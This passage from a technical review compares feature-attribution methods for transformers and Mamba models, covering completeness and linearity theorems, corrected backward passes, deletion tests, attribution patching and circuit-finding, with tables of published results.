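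*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that bears more directly on faithfulness. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear. In the paper, a method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over a chosen baseline distribution. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, have both properties.

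In their setting, a user sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example whether or not raising a feature would raise the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no decision rule can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, the rule's success rates under the two hypotheses sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

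Three functions of a single input can all equal 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, but have slopes of 1, 0 and −5 at x = 2. With a baseline of zero, completeness forces the score at x = 2 to be 2 for all three, so we can't tell from the score whether the function is rising, flat or falling there. In outline, the argument extends to several inputs because linearity lets us treat the inputs of an additive model one at a time.

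Ordinary gradient×input gives these functions scores of 2, 0 and −10. The slopes can be calculated from the scores, but only the first score equals the function's output. The theorem does not apply to gradient×input because the method is not complete for such functions. It is complete for bias-free ReLU networks, but that class is too narrow for the theorem. With a single positive input x, such a network computes a constant times x, so its output determines its slope.

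The corrected backward pass is also outside the theorem as stated, because its scores depend on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. But it has the same problem. If we write a component as z · s(z) and hold s(z) constant in the backward pass, the input's score equals the output whatever the slope of s, so we can't tell from the score whether increasing z would raise or lower the output.

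Bilodeau and colleagues prove a worst-case result about a model's behaviour near an input, so scores that conserve relevance may still do well on a particular trained model or on tests that remove whole tokens. They also point out that once a user has defined the question, evaluating the model repeatedly can answer it better than many attribution methods.

### Removal tests

In 2022, Ali and colleagues tested their two rules, constant attention weights and a constant LayerNorm divisor, separately on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. For text, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, plotting the probability of the correct class. A larger area under this curve means that the top-ranked tokens raise that probability sooner. The table gives this area for film reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and molecules (BACE), and the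 unweighted average over all nine datasets.

| Backward pass | IMDB | SST-2 | BACE | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.737 |
| Divisor constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.777 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.783 |

A random order averaged 0.535. The divisor rule alone achieved about nine tenths of the average improvement, even though its scores still don't sum to the output because it leaves attention's covariance error in place.

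In a second test, Ali and colleagues removed the inputs with the smallest scores first and measured how much the logits changed. The divisor rule alone beat ordinary gradient×input on all nine datasets, while the attention rule alone did worse than gradient×input on three. Using both rules together gave the best result on every dataset in both tests.

Mehri and colleagues ran a similar test on image transformers in 2024. They covered the parts of each image with the highest attributions first and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. A faster fall gave a higher score. For the model ViT-B, they used 1,000 images from each of four datasets. Correcting the backward pass raised the average score of gradient×input only from 37.0 to 38.1, while a random order scored 26.9. On MURA, a collection of medical X-rays, the correction lowered the score from 25.5 to 21.6.

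The same corrections raised the score of another method, FullGrad+, from 48.1 to 62.8. FullGrad+ computes gradient×input at the input of every layer, then adds up these maps and the bias terms. It can therefore benefit from better gradients throughout the network, while gradient×input uses them only at the first layer.

Gradient×input gained more on seven other image transformers, where its average score rose from 30.7 to 45.1. On EVA2-S, its score nearly doubled, from 32.3 to 64.1. FullGrad+'s average score rose from 40.6 to 64.2, again beating corrected gradient×input.

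FullGrad+, the best-performing method on average, does not conserve relevance even with every correction in place. In a model without biases, each layer's scores sum to the output, so adding the maps of L layers gives L times the output. This extra factor does not affect the ranking.

The size of the conservation error was also a poor predictor of performance. On the seven models, the LRP rules of Ali and colleagues had an average error 26 times that of ordinary gradient×input but a higher deletion score (39.8). AttnLRP loses relevance in the softmax, yet its score of 44.9 was almost the same as that of corrected gradient×input, which it beat on four of the seven models.

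### Leaving out one correction at a time

Mehri and colleagues measured the effect of each correction by removing it individually from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, whose MLPs are gated. The table gives the deletion score and a segmentation score, which measures how well the highlighted region matches a human-drawn outline of the object.

| Left out | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 79.4 |
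| Activation-function correction | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Bias terms | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| Half rule | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Attention correction | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Normalisation correction | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Attention and normalisation corrections | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| All corrections to the backward pass | 48.0 | 51.5 |

An exact sum at each layer requires the activation-function correction and the bias terms, but leaving out either lowered the scores by at most 0.2. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the activation functions mostly operate where they are nearly linear. Leaving out the half rule lowered the deletion-test score by 4.7 points, so the doubling that this rule corrects affects rankings in a trained transformer.

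The corrections also interact. Without the normalisation correction, the deletion score fell to 49.9, almost the level of ordinary gradients. Removing the attention correction as well raised it to 61.2, although this made the backward pass less correct. Errors in two components can apparently offset each other in a ranking, as they can in a sum. The segmentation scores do not show this pattern, but they measure agreement with outlines drawn by people, and a classifier may rely on the background.

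*MambaLRP*, also from 2024, contains similar ablations for Mamba models. Leaving out the SiLU correction reduced the gap between the removal curves from 1.978 to 1.943 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 4.618 on ImageNet, so exact conservation through the activation function again made little difference.

### Total or paths?

Most of the corrections also remove paths from the gradient, so they change more than the total. Holding attention weights constant removes the paths through the queries and keys, holding the divisor constant removes the path through the vector's length, and holding SiLU's sigmoid constant removes the path through the sigmoid. If the scores then improve, the reason may be the better total or the removal of paths with misleading derivatives.

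The half rule is the exception because it keeps all paths and changes only their weights, so testing it isolates the effect of the doubling more cleanly than testing the other rules does. The *MambaLRP* experiments also compare the half rule with holding the gate constant, which conserves relevance too.

| Treatment of the gated product | Conserves relevance | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
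| Half rule | Yes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary derivative | No | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant | Yes | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Holding the gate constant makes the product conserve relevance, but it ranked features worse than leaving the doubling in place. Correcting the doubling while keeping both paths gained 0.257 on film reviews and 0.693 on ImageNet. Removing the gate's path while keeping the total correct lost 0.401 and 1.123, more than the correction had gained. The two models are fairly small, but the results are a direct counterexample to choosing a rule because it conserves relevance. They also agree with the preference for equal shares that Achtibat and colleagues found in LLaMA 2.

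### Predicting the effects of patching

Activation patching tests a component by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another and running the rest of the model. This is accurate but takes a separate run for each replacement. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the replacements at once by multiplying each change in activation by the derivative of the output. RelP makes the same estimate using the corrected derivative.

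Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two estimates on 100 pairs of prompts in eight language models. The prompts follow templates such as "After Tom and Ann went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ann". The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two names. They measured the difference between the logits of the two names, then computed the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects of patching.

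For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary derivatives and 0.956 with RelP. RelP did better across the models tested, with large gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream and smaller ones for attention outputs.

The half rule did not contribute to the gain in GPT-2 Large, which has no gated MLPs. Constant attention weights did not contribute either, because the experiments left attention's derivatives unchanged. The remaining candidates are the constant normalisation divisor and the constant multiplier in GELU. The published comparison does not test these two separately, but correcting the activation function made little difference in the ablations on EVA2-S and Mamba, so the divisor is the more likely cause. Neel Nanda, a co-author of *RelP*, had earlier blamed LayerNorm for much of attribution patching's failure on the residual stream.

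A correct sum can't explain the high correlation, because the sum isn't guaranteed to be correct in these experiments, which left attention uncorrected and used differences between two prompts. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the estimates.

A constant divisor can improve the estimates for another reason. Suppose RMSNorm with ε = 0 receives the vector (1, 7), and the output is the second normalised coordinate, 7/5 = 1.4. The table compares the true change in output with the two estimates when another vector replaces (1, 7).

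| New vector | True change | Ordinary derivative | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | −1.2 | −0.192 | −1.2 |
| (1, 0) | −1.4 | −0.028 | −1.4 |
| (1, 7.5) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The vectors (1, 7) and (7, 1) have the same length, so the divisor is the same for both, and treating it as constant gives the exact change. The ordinary derivative extrapolates from tiny changes, and a tiny decrease in the second coordinate also reduces the divisor. Replacing (1, 7) with (1, 0) changes the divisor, but the estimate is still exact because a numerator of zero gives zero whatever the divisor.

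For the small increase from 7 to 7.5, the ordinary derivative is accurate and the constant divisor overstates the change by a factor of more than 50. The more faithful backward pass therefore depends on the size and kind of change. Patching and removal tests make large changes, and patching between similar prompts probably leaves the lengths of many vectors roughly unchanged. A constant divisor can do better on both kinds of test even if the scores never sum to the output.

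### Finding circuits

Arora and colleagues tested whether high-scoring neurons control a model's behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of sentences in which the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For each set, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. They then evaluated the circuit on 40 new pairs, replacing all the other neurons' activations with their averages.

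About 200 neurons chosen with RelP scores were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits chosen with integrated gradients, which takes more computation, needed more neurons for the same result. The evaluation used the original model, so the result can't be an artefact of the replacement model.

This is good evidence that the scores found neurons that matter, but weaker evidence of why they did. The comparison with integrated gradients changes the whole method, so it does not isolate the effect of any one rule. The main experiment also used differences between paired prompts, so the scores had no guaranteed sum, and it chose neurons only by how their scores ranked.

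Arora and colleagues also report that RelP is the best-performing attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for circuit-finding methods, but a method that uses plain gradients had the same average, 0.08. So the advantage of a corrected backward pass on subject-verb agreement may not extend to every circuit-finding task.

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) provides another comparison with ordinary gradients, using neurons inside attention heads. It tests three language models on 12 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. The method selects the neurons expected to raise the correct answer's logit the most, then changes their activations to make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy after changing 64 neurons. "Abstractive" tasks have answers that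 do not appear in the prompt, and "extractive" tasks have answers that do.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractive, Llama 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Abstractive, Qwen 3 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Abstractive, Gemma 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Extractive, Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Extractive, Qwen 3 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Extractive, Gemma 3 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The corrected gradient did better in three of the six cases and worse in the other three, with a slightly higher average (0.67 against 0.64). The paper concludes that correcting the gradient helps consistently, which is a generous reading of these figures. The smaller benefit fits RelP's modest gains for attention outputs. This comparison does not test the effect of conservation, because the method's rules for attention do not guarantee it.

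Some neurons with the highest predicted benefits lowered the correct logit when changed one at a time. The full method starts from the corrected gradient, then repeatedly reruns the model to adjust which neurons to change and by how much. This raised the average accuracy for 64 neurons from 0.67 to 0.92, a much larger gain than correcting the gradient produced.
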